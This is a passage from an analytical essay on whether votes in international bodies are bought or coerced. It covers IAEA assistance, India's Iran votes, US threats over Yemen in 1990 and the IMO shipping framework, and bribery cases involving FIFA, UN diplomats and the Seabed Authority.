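where $d$ is the distance from the United States. The sum is positive when $d$ is above 0.45, so a seat appears to help only countries that disagree fairly often with Washington. Getmansky calculates that for countries at 0.75 or more, a seat raises the chance of assistance by about 10 percentage points. For the closest US allies, it goes with a fall of about 70 points. The likely reason is that rich allies with advanced nuclear industries often sit on the Board and don't ask for help.

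The evidence for the 10-point increase is fairly weak. The estimate of 14.55 is significant only at the 10 percent level. The model also lacks country baselines like those Kuziemko and Werker used, so lasting differences between countries could explain part of the result. Getmansky repeated the analysis without the half of the observations closest to the United States and called the results similar. But the formula then becomes −23.64 + 29.58$d$, which is positive only when $d$ is above 0.80. A country at 0.75 would therefore lose from a seat, although it would gain under the full-sample formula.

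Board membership in general had no significant effect on the amount of assistance, but designated members far from the United States received more. A country like South Africa, at a distance of about 0.75, received an estimated 77 percent more than a similar country that was not a designated member, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 to 159 percent. Applied to the average sum, that is about $310,000 a year. Elected members, whose position is closest to that of temporary members of the Security Council, did not receive significantly more.

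A seat might also bring assistance for innocent reasons. Board members approve the projects, and their diplomats may learn how to write a successful proposal. Getmansky had no data on which countries applied, because the Agency does not publish requests or refusals.

At most, the study shows that rewards follow seats for some countries. It did not use the Board's votes, so it cannot show that rewards follow votes or change them. Syria, Getmansky's own example, served on the Board in 2005 and 2006, when it was receiving about half a million dollars a year. Afterwards it received $1,296,000 and then $838,000, which the Board had approved during its term. Yet if the United States was paying for Syria's support, it did not get it on the most important vote of the term, in February 2006, when only Syria, Cuba and Venezuela voted against the resolution on Iran.

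Assistance also seems to reward countries that accept stricter inspections. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can look for nuclear activities that a government has not declared. Getmansky found that countries far from the United States were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive assistance after joining the Protocol. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year on average before 2009, when it signed the Protocol and received $455,700. The Agency does not formally make the Protocol a condition of assistance, but many of its members see assistance as a way to encourage countries to join. Assistance used this way is more like the Montreal Protocol's fund than a payment for a vote.

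### How close the votes on Iran have been

Iran has been the main subject of contested votes since 2005. Opponents of the resolutions have never come close to winning.

| Resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| November 2009 | 25 | 3 | 6 |
| June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
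| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 |

Support was lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022, but it hardly changed between those two years, although many of the elected seats changed hands. Russia and China voted against all four resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Burkina Faso joined them in November 2024 (Erlanger 2024, *U.N. Watchdog Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program Secrecy*) and again in June 2025, and Niger joined them in November 2025. Both countries have military governments with close ties to Russia, which may explain their votes even if they received no payment.

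Nineteen votes are more than half of 35, so the abstaining members could not have stopped these resolutions. Even if every member that abstained or was absent in November 2024 had voted no, the resolution would have passed by 19 to 16. Suppose its opponents had persuaded $x$ supporters and $y$ of the other members to vote against it. The resolution would have failed only if

$$19 - x \le 3 + x + y, \quad\text{or}\quad 2x + y \ge 16$$

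Opponents could have blocked the resolution by persuading eight supporters to vote against it, or two supporters and twelve abstainers. Switching a supporter's vote changes the margin by two, compared with one for an abstainer, but most of the supporters are the United States and its allies, whose votes would be expensive to buy.

The sponsors already have enough votes to pass a resolution, so they would be paying only for a more impressive majority. The members most worth courting are large developing countries that usually abstain, such as India in 2005, because their support makes it harder for Iran to dismiss a resolution as Western.

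### India's votes of 2005 and 2006

In July 2005 the United States agreed to share civilian nuclear technology with India. This was a major concession, because India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal still needed approval from Congress and from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

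India also had good relations with Iran and wanted to build a gas pipeline from there. Its foreign minister visited Tehran in early September. According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *A Nuclear Iran Still Unacceptable to India*, Ambassador David Mulford then told India's foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, that he was disappointed by the minister's public statements there.

Varadarajan (2005), in *India, Iran and the Congressional hearings on the Indo-U.S. nuclear deal*, reported that on 8 September members of a House committee explicitly linked the deal to India's policy on Iran for the first time. Congressman Tom Lantos, who supported the deal, said that "there is a quid pro quo in international relations" and that he expected India to reciprocate, according to *India falls flat in face of West's bullying tactics* in the Sri Lankan newspaper The Sunday Times.

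Even so, India looked unlikely to vote yes. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington, argued that India could not easily support referring Iran to the Security Council. Ramachandran (2005) reports in *Indian vote surprises Iran* that Iran's embassy in New Delhi later said India had opposed the resolution all week and had twice rejected earlier drafts.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom presented a new draft on 23 September that found Iran in non-compliance but left the next step to a later meeting. The Board adopted it the next day by 22 votes to 1. Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists India among the supporters, Venezuela as the only opponent, and Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa among the 12 that abstained.

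By January 2006 the next question was whether to report Iran to the Security Council. Mulford told an Indian news agency that if India did not support this, the effect on Congress would be "devastating" and the deal would die there. The Indian government called him in the next day. It later told parliament that he had expressed regret and said his remarks had been taken out of context (Ministry of External Affairs, *Alleged Remarks by US Ambassador*, 2006). The State Department called the remarks his "personal opinion" (AsiaNews, 2006).

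The context softens the warning only a little. Outlook India's *The Mulford Madness* carries the full text that the US embassy released, in which Mulford said that India should decide according to its own interests and that the administration did not want the deal to fail. But he also said that the United States had already made the same observation to the Indian government, so the interview made public a warning that India had received in private.

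On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran, and India again voted in favour. In December 2006 Congress passed the law that allowed the deal, and it approved the final agreement in 2008.

### The claim of coercion

Stephen Rademaker headed the State Department's bureau for non-proliferation at the time of the votes. In February 2007 he spoke to about 20 people at a research institute in New Delhi. The journalist Siddharth Varadarajan was there, and his *More on Rademaker, India and Iran* (2007) quotes Rademaker as saying, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced."

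Mulford said in a statement that Rademaker was no longer a US official and that the remarks attributed to him were "inaccurate". *Americans disown Rademaker* (Varadarajan, 2007) recounts the reply from Varadarajan's newspaper, The Hindu, that he had taken detailed notes and stood by the quotation. Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, also said that Rademaker had been misquoted. Rademaker had not complained about the report when Varadarajan discussed it in March. By then he was working for a lobbying firm that the Indian government paid, so he had little reason to embarrass his client with an invented story.

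The quotation is probably accurate, but "coerced" was Rademaker's description of something already on the public record. He said the hearings in Congress had been decisive. He may not have been among the officials who negotiated the deal, and nothing in Varadarajan's account suggests that Rademaker revealed a secret threat. His words are good evidence of how a senior official understood the votes, but not independent proof of why India cast them.

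### India's own account

India gave its reasons on the day of the first vote. The Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) calls the finding of non-compliance "not justified" and says it would be inaccurate to describe the situation as a threat to international peace. India still supported the resolution because it allowed more time for diplomacy and kept the matter within the Agency for the moment. Saran told reporters that the main aim had been to prevent an immediate referral to the Security Council (Suhrawardy, *India Claims to Have Averted Major Confrontation Over Iran*, 2005).

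These are good reasons not to vote against the resolution. They don't explain why India voted yes instead of abstaining, as 12 other members did, even though it rejected the resolution's central finding. The resolution would have passed without India by 21 votes to 1, so India did not need to vote yes to secure the delay. India could have promised its vote earlier in exchange for softer wording, but it did not claim this in its published explanation.

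The vote of February 2006 is easier to explain without American pressure. In the Indian Embassy's *Prime Minister's Suo Motu Statement on Iran* (2006), Manmohan Singh told parliament that Iran had resumed enriching uranium and that India could not ignore the spread of nuclear technology in its neighbourhood. He also pointed out that Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen had supported the resolution. According to Iran Watch's tally, all five had abstained in September. India could therefore have supported the second resolution for the same reasons they did. Singh's claim that India's position had been consistent is less convincing, because in September India had objected to any referral at that stage.

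Private conversations fit both explanations. Days after the first vote, an Indian foreign ministry official, Hamid Ali Rao, told a US diplomat, "We have to be reassured about what we'll get for these decisions," according to a leaked cable quoted by Dawn. Rao evidently expected something in return, but a government that had already agreed on terms would not have needed to ask. The Hindu's *U.S. was alarmed by growing flak for India's Iran nuclear vote* (2011) cites another cable, from the following month, in which US diplomats warned that "dallying with Iran" put the nuclear deal at risk. However, in a cable published by MEI, a senior Indian official, Menon, told visiting US senators that India voted against Iran because it did not want another nuclear power nearby, though he had an obvious reason to tell them this. Saran also later denied, in an interview with The Hindu, that Mulford had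 been pressuring him.

India voted against Iran again in November 2009, according to its Ministry of External Affairs' *Vote in Favour of IAEA* (2009), a year after the deal was complete. This counts against the idea that India opposed Iran only to get the deal through Congress, although it still had reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In June 2022, when Iran's nuclear programme was much more advanced than in 2005, India was one of only three members that abstained, so fear of nuclear neighbours does not by itself explain both votes.

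### Whether "bought" is the right word

US pressure probably changed India's vote in September 2005, most likely from an abstention to a yes. India had opposed the earlier drafts and disputed the finding it voted for, and members of Congress had just told it what they expected. India may well have voted the same way in February without Mulford's warning. Neither resolution depended on India's vote, so the United States gained only a broader majority.

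"Pressured" describes even the first vote better than "bought". The United States had promised the deal in July for wider strategic reasons, and India risked losing it if it didn't vote as the United States wanted. Under Eldar's definition, which includes threats, this would still be vote-buying. But the value of the deal can't be treated as the price of a Board vote, because the United States was not offering it for that vote alone, and no one knows how much less would have secured the vote.

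The evidence does not support the claim that votes are bought across the Board as a whole either. The extra technical assistance is small and uncertain, and nobody has shown that it depends on how members vote.

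## Threats instead of payments

If a voter gives in to a threat, as India probably did when it voted against Iran in 2005, the state that made the threat pays nothing for the vote.

### When a threat is cheaper

A promise costs the sender something when the voter complies, and a threat costs it something when the voter doesn't. Suppose a reward costs the sender $b$, a punishment costs it $c$, and a share $p$ of voters comply in either case. The average cost per voter is $pb$ for promises and $(1-p)c$ for threats, so threats are cheaper when

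$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If rewarding a voter who complies and punishing one who refuses each cost $10 million, threats are cheaper than promises once more than half of the voters comply. When 90 percent comply, promises cost an average of $9 million per voter and threats cost $1 million.

A state that uses threats also avoids paying voters who would have voted its way anyway. In the earlier example of 100 Council members, the United States rewarded 60 to change ten votes. If it had used threats to the same effect, it would have spent nothing on those 60, but the other 40 would have defied it, and it would then have had to punish them or lose credibility.

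Threats run a serious risk of not being believed, because punishment can't undo a vote and the sender's main reason to carry out a threat is to influence later votes. A government that sees an even chance of losing $20 million should respond roughly as it would to a guaranteed payment of $10 million, and give in if its reservation price is lower than that.

Some threats are more credible because carrying them out would do the sender little harm. Refusing a visa to one official does the sender almost none, while tariffs raise prices for its own consumers. Stopping aid saves money, but the sender gives up whatever the aid was achieving.

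A threat gives the government that receives it a new reason to depend less on the sender. Offering a bribe doesn't have this drawback, because a government that turns it down is no worse off than before.

### Yemen in 1990

In November 1990 the United States wanted the UN Security Council to authorize force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Secretary of State James Baker lobbied the other members himself. He warned Malaysia's foreign minister that voting the wrong way would damage relations with the United States, according to Global Policy Forum, which published passages from his memoir. Pilger writes in *Diplomacy* that Zaire was offered debt forgiveness and military equipment. Baker also flew to Yemen's capital a week before the vote, though he later wrote that he knew it was "a long shot".

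*Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* passed with 12 votes in favour, including those of Malaysia and Zaire. Cuba and Yemen voted against it and China abstained, according to the UN Security Council's voting record. Nine votes were enough, so Yemen's vote was not pivotal. Its support would still have been valuable because it was the only Arab state on the Council. That also made its support hard to win, since the Arab world was deeply divided over a US attack.

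A US official reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that this was the most expensive vote he would ever cast. Accounts differ on how the remark became known, and none of them names the speaker:

- In MERIP's *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (1991), an interview published about four months after the vote, the interviewee recalls reading the remark in the *New York Times*, which attributed it to a US official.
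- Pilger has a "senior American diplomat" saying it to the ambassador minutes after the vote.
- Common Dreams (2010) has a US diplomat saying it as soon as the ambassador lowered his hand, and an open microphone carrying it throughout the UN headquarters.

The interview is the earliest of the three accounts, so it is safest to attribute the remark to an unnamed US official. If he spoke after the vote, as in the two later accounts, the remark came too late to change Yemen's decision and could only have served as a warning to other governments about future votes. Baker may have made a similar threat in Yemen beforehand, but the memoir passage about his trip mentions only "hoping to persuade" the Yemenis.

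Pilger reports that the United States stopped a $70 million aid programme within three days. That is more than four times the extra US aid that Kuziemko and Werker linked to a year on the Council. But Pilger was a fierce critic of the war, and US aid records would be better evidence of the amount and timing. He also mentions that Saudi Arabia expelled 800,000 Yemeni workers, which may have hurt Yemen more than the loss of aid. But Yemen had also condemned the Saudi king for inviting in foreign forces, so the expulsions weren't necessarily a punishment for the vote.

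If the United States did threaten Yemen before the vote, the threat failed. But the United States lost little by carrying it out, and governments that later considered opposing the United States could see what had happened to Yemen.

### The shipping vote of 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. In April 2025 they considered the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge large ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Ships that fell short of a fuel standard would pay into a fund, which would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries (Zaritsky and Patrick 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*).

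US diplomats walked out of the April talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan. Members approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16 with 24 abstentions. But they still had to adopt it formally at a second meeting in October, so the United States had six months to change their minds.

In August, Rubio, Lutnick and two other US cabinet members warned in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025) that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if their effort to defeat the framework failed. The State Department then contacted other member states privately, according to *US tells countries to reject UN ship fuel emissions deal* (2025), a Reuters report in the Denver Gazette. A week before the October vote, a second statement listed possible punishments, including visa restrictions, higher port fees, sanctions and bans on ships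 entering US ports.

The United States publicly threatened to punish countries that supported the framework, but only if it was adopted. This condition made the threats easier to make, because if the framework was blocked, the United States would not have to punish anyone, however many countries had defied it. The condition also gave each country less reason to comply, since one vote would rarely decide the outcome. Private threats tied to a country's own vote would not have this weakness.

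IMO members never voted on adopting the Net-Zero Framework. Brazil had asked for that vote, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and under the IMO's rules a procedural motion comes first. On 17 October the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. 21 countries abstained and eight did not attend, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*.

A few governments could have decided the result. If four of the 57 had voted no, the motion would have failed on a 53 to 53 tie. It would also have failed if eight of the abstainers had voted no.

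China, India, Panama and many others had supported the framework in April but later voted for delay, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention. Some Pacific island states, which had abstained in April because they thought the plan too weak, moved the other way. At least 14 of the 63 April supporters did not vote against the delay.

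In public, supporters of delay argued for time and unity. Saudi Arabia's delegate said that the IMO could not adopt the framework as "a divided house", and Singapore said that members needed longer to consider it. Brazil replied that postponement amounted to rejection, because the framework's dates would have to be renegotiated. But Seas At Risk, which campaigned for the framework, cautions in *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* that countries voting to adjourn did not necessarily oppose the framework.

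The motion also made it easier for governments to give in. A government that had approved the framework in April could vote to delay it without disowning its earlier vote, so it probably took less pressure to make it vote for delay than for rejection.

### The US account and the critics' account

*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, a *New York Times* report by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, draws on nine diplomats' accounts of private threats made during the campaign. They said US officials had told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and had warned Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly called several small Caribbean and Latin American countries himself. Two of the sources said a Jamaican negotiator was told he would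 never be able to visit the United States again. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), European Commission officials similarly said that Americans had targeted European negotiators personally.

The White House, the State Department and the Energy Department denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone. They acknowledged derailing the deal and said they had been open about the consequences for countries that supported it. In their view, they were protecting Americans from a tax imposed by an unaccountable UN body. The White House accused the IMO of bullying countries into accepting a bad policy. A State Department official said US work with Saudi Arabia had helped countries with doubts vote against the plan.

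The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the October statement, the United States publicly threatened sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies, so it did threaten individuals as well as states. The remaining dispute is over whether its diplomats repeated those threats in person, and how harshly. The diplomats who say they did spoke anonymously, but their accounts match one another and the published list of punishments, so they are probably right about the substance.

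It is harder to establish that the threats changed votes. Researchers at University College London, quoted in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, saw the changes since April as evidence that they did. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries, also claimed success. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the threats' effect, since supporters of the framework would like to blame bullying for their defeat and US officials would like the credit.

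Governments also had other reasons to change position. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that Saudi Arabia and other oil producers offered "sweeteners" to countries that voted against the plan, so some votes may have followed promises instead of threats. Greece gave way to its shipping industry as well as to the United States, according to E&E News' *Trump's anti-climate crusade crashes EU's COP30 preparations*. China had much less to fear from US pressure than Jamaica did. Still, the threats probably decided the result, because only four countries had to switch from opposing the delay to supporting it.

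The campaign cost the United States little compared with what it had at stake. Zaritsky and Patrick cite an estimate that emissions charges would cost about $15 per American per year by 2030, or roughly $5 billion nationwide. Paying each of the 57 countries $16 million, the average yearly gain from a Council seat, would have cost about $900 million. Much of that would have gone to governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, that needed no persuading.

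### What the delay achieved

The framework regained some of its lost support within months. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering it. At the next committee meeting, in April and May, 59 countries instead accepted it as the basis for further work, according to a summary by the London researchers in WorldPorts' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Five of them had voted for delay in October, and ten others had abstained or taken no position. The exact total is uncertain, because the changes listed in the summary add up to only 51 supporters.

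The State Department nevertheless claimed success because the IMO had agreed to consider alternatives without a carbon price. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the department named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners.

In December 2026 the members put off the decision again. They did not hold the special session planned for adopting the framework and will return to the question in 2027, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). They approved a weaker text as the basis for talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text leaves the emissions targets open and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The measures cannot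 take effect before 2029.

Members could still technically adopt the original framework, but Schuler considers this increasingly unlikely (*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). The threats of 2025 cannot fully explain this. Oil producers opposed the plan for their own reasons, and 107 shipping organizations asked for a compromise before the December meeting (Schuler, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*, 2026). But the October vote gave opponents time to reopen a deal that members had already approved, so the threats may have had a lasting effect on the rules even though they influenced some voters for only a few months.

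### Why some governments gave in

| Threat | How the United States delivered it | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 1990 | In private | One government | Voted with the United States |
| Yemen, 1990 | Unclear before the vote | One government | Voted against and lost aid |
| Shipping, April 2025 | General warning | Every supporter of the framework | 63 countries supported it anyway |
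| Shipping, October 2025 | Public statements and private warnings | Every supporter, especially small states | 57 countries voted for delay and 49 against |

A public threat is easier to believe than a private one, because the sender will look weak if it doesn't follow through. But giving in to it is more embarrassing, as India's government found in 2006 when the US ambassador's warning appeared in the press. A private threat lets a government present its vote as its own choice. In the shipping campaign, the public statements made the threats credible, and particular governments learned in private calls what they stood to lose. This may be why the October threats worked better than the vague warning in April, although the United States also had more time, more help from its allies and an easier question to put to the vote.

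Threatening many countries helps the country making the threats only if most of them comply. Punishing 63 countries at once would disrupt US trade and diplomacy, so each could reasonably doubt that it would suffer much. A government threatened alone does not have this protection. The United States could get around this problem in October because it did not need all 63 to comply and could concentrate on those with the most to lose.

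Those were mostly small countries that depended on the United States, but dependence does not guarantee compliance. A threat, like a bribe, has to outweigh what the voter cares about in the decision itself. Yemen was poor and received US aid, but would not endorse an attack on an Arab country. Vanuatu, a small island state threatened by climate change, condemned the delay.

A threat aimed at an individual diplomat may not have to outweigh his whole country's interests. Losing the right to enter the United States would matter a great deal to a diplomat with family or work there, but would cost his country little or no money. Threatening him may therefore work where threatening his government would not, if he can influence how his country votes.

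## Bribes paid to individual officials

A bribe to an official, like a threat against one, has to outweigh only what the official himself has at stake. He bears almost none of the decision's cost to his country, but he risks his career and possibly prison. If exposure would cost him $L$ and he puts its probability at $q$, his reservation price is

$$qL + s$$

where $s$ is whatever it takes to overcome his scruples. An official who sees a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million in future income would want at least $100,000. His government might want $20 million for the same vote if the decision would do the country that much harm.

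Bribing an official is cheaper than paying his government but less reliable, because most diplomats vote on instructions. A bribed delegate can deliver his country's vote only if his government leaves the choice to him. The people who chose the hosts of football's World Cup had no government to instruct them, so their votes were more valuable to a buyer.

### How FIFA chose World Cup hosts

FIFA, which governs international football, is a private association registered in Switzerland. It has had as many as 209 members, all of them national football associations. An executive committee of 24 people used to choose the host of each World Cup, so 13 votes were enough to win. The associations elected the committee's president at their congress, and six continental confederations appointed the other members, according to a U.S. Department of Justice indictment of 14 people (2015). The committee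 usually voted by secret ballot. FIFA earned $3.48 billion from television and marketing rights to the 2010 World Cup.

### The $10 million for South Africa's bid

In 2004 FIFA's executive committee chose between Morocco, South Africa and Egypt as host of the 2010 World Cup. Prosecutors allege that a representative of Morocco's bid offered $1 million to Jack Warner, a committee member from Trinidad who also led CONCACAF, the confederation for North and Central America and the Caribbean. They allege that officials of FIFA, the South African government and the South African bid then offered $10 million to the Caribbean Football Union, which Warner also ran, to "support the African diaspora". In return, Warner and two other committee members would vote for South Africa. The indictment names neither of the others, but one is plainly Chuck Blazer, the American who was Warner's deputy at CONCACAF.

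The offer came to $3.3 million per vote, but Warner did not share it equally. He promised Blazer $1 million and paid about $750,000, in one wire transfer and two cheques. A courier flew the last cheque from Trinidad to New York, where a banker collected it and took it to the Bahamas.

Warner waited almost four years for the money. The South African government could not arrange to pay from public funds, so in early 2008 a senior FIFA official sent the $10 million in three transfers, using money that FIFA would otherwise have given South Africa to organize the tournament. The three men had to trust South Africa to pay after it had won the right to host, and South Africa had only their word for how they had voted.

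Within a week of the first transfer of money for Caribbean football, Warner used $200,000 of it to pay down a personal loan, which suggests a bribe rather than an open and legitimate side payment. Blazer's guilty plea is stronger evidence. In November 2013 he told a judge that he and others on the committee "agreed to accept bribes" in connection with the choice of South Africa, according to the BBC's *Blazer court transcript*. His plea does not establish who in South Africa knew about the arrangement, and Global News reports that South African officials deny paying bribes.

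South Africa beat Morocco 14 votes to 10. If Warner, Blazer and the third member had all voted for Morocco, it would have won 13 to 11. But Warner might have voted for South Africa even without the $10 million, because he already had ties to South African football. A relative of his had arranged matches in South Africa, and prosecutors allege that Warner once sent the same relative to Paris to collect a briefcase of cash from a South African bid official.

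A bribe can also fail to win the vote. The committee chose France to host the 1998 World Cup, although Blazer admitted helping to arrange a bribe over the choice. Fortune (2015) cites a court document alleging that Morocco paid the bribe to another FIFA official.

### What prosecutors allege about Russia and Qatar

In December 2010 the committee chose Russia as host for 2018 and Qatar for 2022. In a 2020 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Warner received $5 million to vote for Russia and that Rafael Salguero of Guatemala was promised $1 million. It also accused Ricardo Teixeira of Brazil, Nicolás Leoz of Paraguay and an unnamed Argentine official of taking bribes to vote for Qatar, but gave no sums.

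The account of Warner's payment is the most detailed. Ten offshore shell companies sent him more than two dozen transfers between November 2010 and April 2011. A month before the vote, an associate of an adviser to FIFA's president wrote to Warner's assistant that he was worried about Warner's "ability to keep his promise when the time comes." The ballot was secret, so the associate had reason to worry. Paying in instalments before and after the vote gave each side some protection. In April the adviser wrote that "the 5 is complete" and asked for written confirmation.

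Some of the accounts that paid Warner had also exchanged money with US companies working for Russia's bid. This link does not show who ordered the payments. TribLive reported that the Kremlin and Alexey Sorokin, who led the bid, denied any part in bribery. Qatar has also denied buying votes.

Claims that officials sold their votes on World Cup hosts remain allegations. In the first FIFA trial, the jury convicted two South American football officials, Juan Ángel Napout and José Maria Marin, and acquitted a third, Manuel Burga. An appeals court upheld both convictions (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023). But the district court's earlier ruling in *United States v. Napout* describes a case about bribes for broadcasting and marketing contracts, so the verdicts do not establish whether anyone sold a hosting vote.

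Even if the allegations are true, the bribes may not have decided either result. Only 22 members voted, because FIFA had suspended two after a sting by the *Sunday Times*. Russia won in the second round with 13 votes. If Warner and Salguero had voted for another bid, Russia would have had 11, one short of a majority, but it was far ahead and would probably have won the next round. Qatar beat the United States 14 to 8 in its final round. If the three accused members had voted for the United States instead, the vote would have been tied 11–11.

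### The cash envelopes of 2011

Five months later, a candidate for FIFA's presidency needed support in the full congress, where each association has one vote. Prosecutors allege that he sent about $364,000 to pay for a meeting of Caribbean football officials at a hotel in Trinidad. After the candidate spoke, Warner told the officials to collect a "gift" from a conference room. They went in one at a time, and each received an envelope with $40,000 in cash.

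One association's representative reported the money to Blazer that day. Blazer informed FIFA, although he had deposited his last cheque from Warner only a week earlier. Warner was furious and told the officials, "Our business is our business." He resigned from all his football posts within weeks. In July the candidate sent him $1.2 million, equal to the contents of 30 envelopes. The payment may have reimbursed Warner for the cash, rewarded him for arranging the meeting or bought his silence.

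### John Ashe and Ng Lap Seng

Ng Lap Seng, a billionaire property developer from Macau, paid two diplomats to help him win United Nations support for a multibillion-dollar conference centre he hoped to build in the city. They were John Ashe, the ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda, who was President of the General Assembly in 2013 and 2014, and Francis Lorenzo, a deputy ambassador of the Dominican Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman Of Macau-Based Real Estate Development Company Convicted At Trial* puts the bribes at more than $1.3 million over several years. A case summary by the law firm A&O Shearman gives a total of about $1.2 million, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese billionaire Ng Lap-seng gets four years in US prison* gives $1.7 million.

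Much of the money looked like pay. Ng funded a media company and made Lorenzo its president. The company employed Ashe's wife as a consultant, though she did no work. Ng also sent money to a company linked to Lorenzo's brother and to an account that Ashe had opened to finance his presidency. Some payments were in cash.

In February 2012, Ashe and Lorenzo submitted a document claiming that the UN needed the centre, and more than a year later they revised it to name Ng's company as a partner. The Secretary-General circulated it as an official document of the General Assembly. The two diplomats could give Ng's project this appearance of UN backing without persuading any other government, whereas a resolution would have required the votes of many countries. Although Ng did not buy a vote with his payments, the judge told him that he had prevented "legitimate debate of the pros and cons" of the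 centre, according to Newsday.

Ashe also took more than $800,000 from Sheri Yan, who ran a foundation and was sentenced to 20 months in prison for the bribes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Head Of Foundation Sentenced To 20 Months In Prison*. His total income from bribes may have been well over $1 million, far less than the roughly $10 million in fisheries aid that Japan gave his country in 1997. The favours differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with an official asking a lower price than his government.

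US agents arrested Ng in September 2015 and accused him of misleading customs officers about $4.5 million in cash he had brought into the country. Prosecutors brought bribery charges the following month. Ashe died in 2016 before trial, and the charges against him were dropped. In July 2017 a jury convicted Ng on all six counts, including bribery. He was sentenced to four years in prison, fined $1 million and ordered to forfeit another $1.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Macau Billionaire Sentenced To 48 Months In Prison*. Lorenzo pleaded guilty and became a government witness. In 2019 he was sentenced to 250 hours of community service, restitution of more than $200,000 and forfeiture of $1 million, according to the law firm Willkie. An official who expects to be able to cooperate if caught has less to fear from prison, so he will accept a smaller bribe.

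### The job offer at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. In 2024 its head, Michael Lodge, sought another term as Kiribati's nominee, and Leticia Carvalho ran against him as Brazil's candidate. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fight over seabed agency leadership turns nasty* (2024) reports that Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, urged Carvalho to leave the race and confirmed to the *New York Times* that he had offered her a job. According to the marine science blog Southern Fried Science, the job was a senior post in the Authority's secretariat, and Tito said Lodge had approved the offer.

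Lodge denied any involvement. Carvalho called the approach an attempted bribe, while Tito said he had only suggested she step aside, according to Mining Weekly's *The future of deep sea mining hinges on a contentious election*. Tito's confirmation makes it likely that he mentioned a job. The claim that Lodge approved it depends on Tito's word, and no court has examined it.

A buyer who persuades the only rival to withdraw does not need to buy any votes. The payment would also have cost Kiribati nothing, because the Authority would have paid Carvalho's salary, just as the alleged bribe over South Africa's bid came from FIFA's own money. Carvalho stayed in the race, and the member states elected her that August (International Seabed Authority, 2024).

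### How the schemes came to light

| Scheme | Price per person | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bid, 2004 | $3.3 million on average, of which Blazer got about $750,000 | Blazer's cooperation with investigators | 11 years from vote to public charges |
| Russia's bid, 2010 (alleged) | $5 million to Warner, $1 million promised to Salguero | US criminal investigation | 9 years from vote to charges |
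| FIFA presidency, 2011 | $40,000 | Report by one of the associations | Same day, with criminal charges four years later |
| Ashe and Lorenzo | $600,000 to $850,000 on average from Ng | Public case began with Ng's arrest over undeclared purposes for cash | More than 3 years from first document to charges |
| Seabed Authority, 2024 (disputed) | A senior job | Press interviews | Before the election, with no known charges |

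Blazer had worked with the FBI and the US tax authorities before the 2015 indictments, according to CBS Sports' *Blazer guilty plea unsealed, includes admissions of World Cup bribes*. His evidence mattered because people inside these schemes rarely reported them. The 2020 indictment describes eleven groups of schemes, most involving broadcasting and marketing rights. Prosecutors say only one, the envelopes of 2011, was disclosed to FIFA or the two confederations involved.

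Court records cover only the schemes that were discovered, and nobody knows what share of all schemes that is, so the records cannot show how common bribery is. Ten known cases would imply 20 in total if investigators discover half of all schemes, but 200 if they discover one in twenty.

The known prices are also unrepresentative. Large transfers through US banks leave records that American prosecutors can obtain, while a job for a relative or a small cash payment may leave almost none, so undetected bribes may be smaller. But court records also omit most officials who turned down an offer, and these officials might have demanded far more or refused any sum. The table shows what particular people accepted or discussed, and a buyer could not expect to win over a randomly chosen official for the same amount. Witnesses such as Blazer and Lorenzo also hoped for lighter sentences, so they had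 a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear.

Late discovery of a bribe may lead to punishment for the people who took the money, but it does not reverse a decision that has already benefited the buyer. South Africa hosted its World Cup five years before the first indictment, and Russia hosted its own before prosecutors described the alleged payments to Warner.

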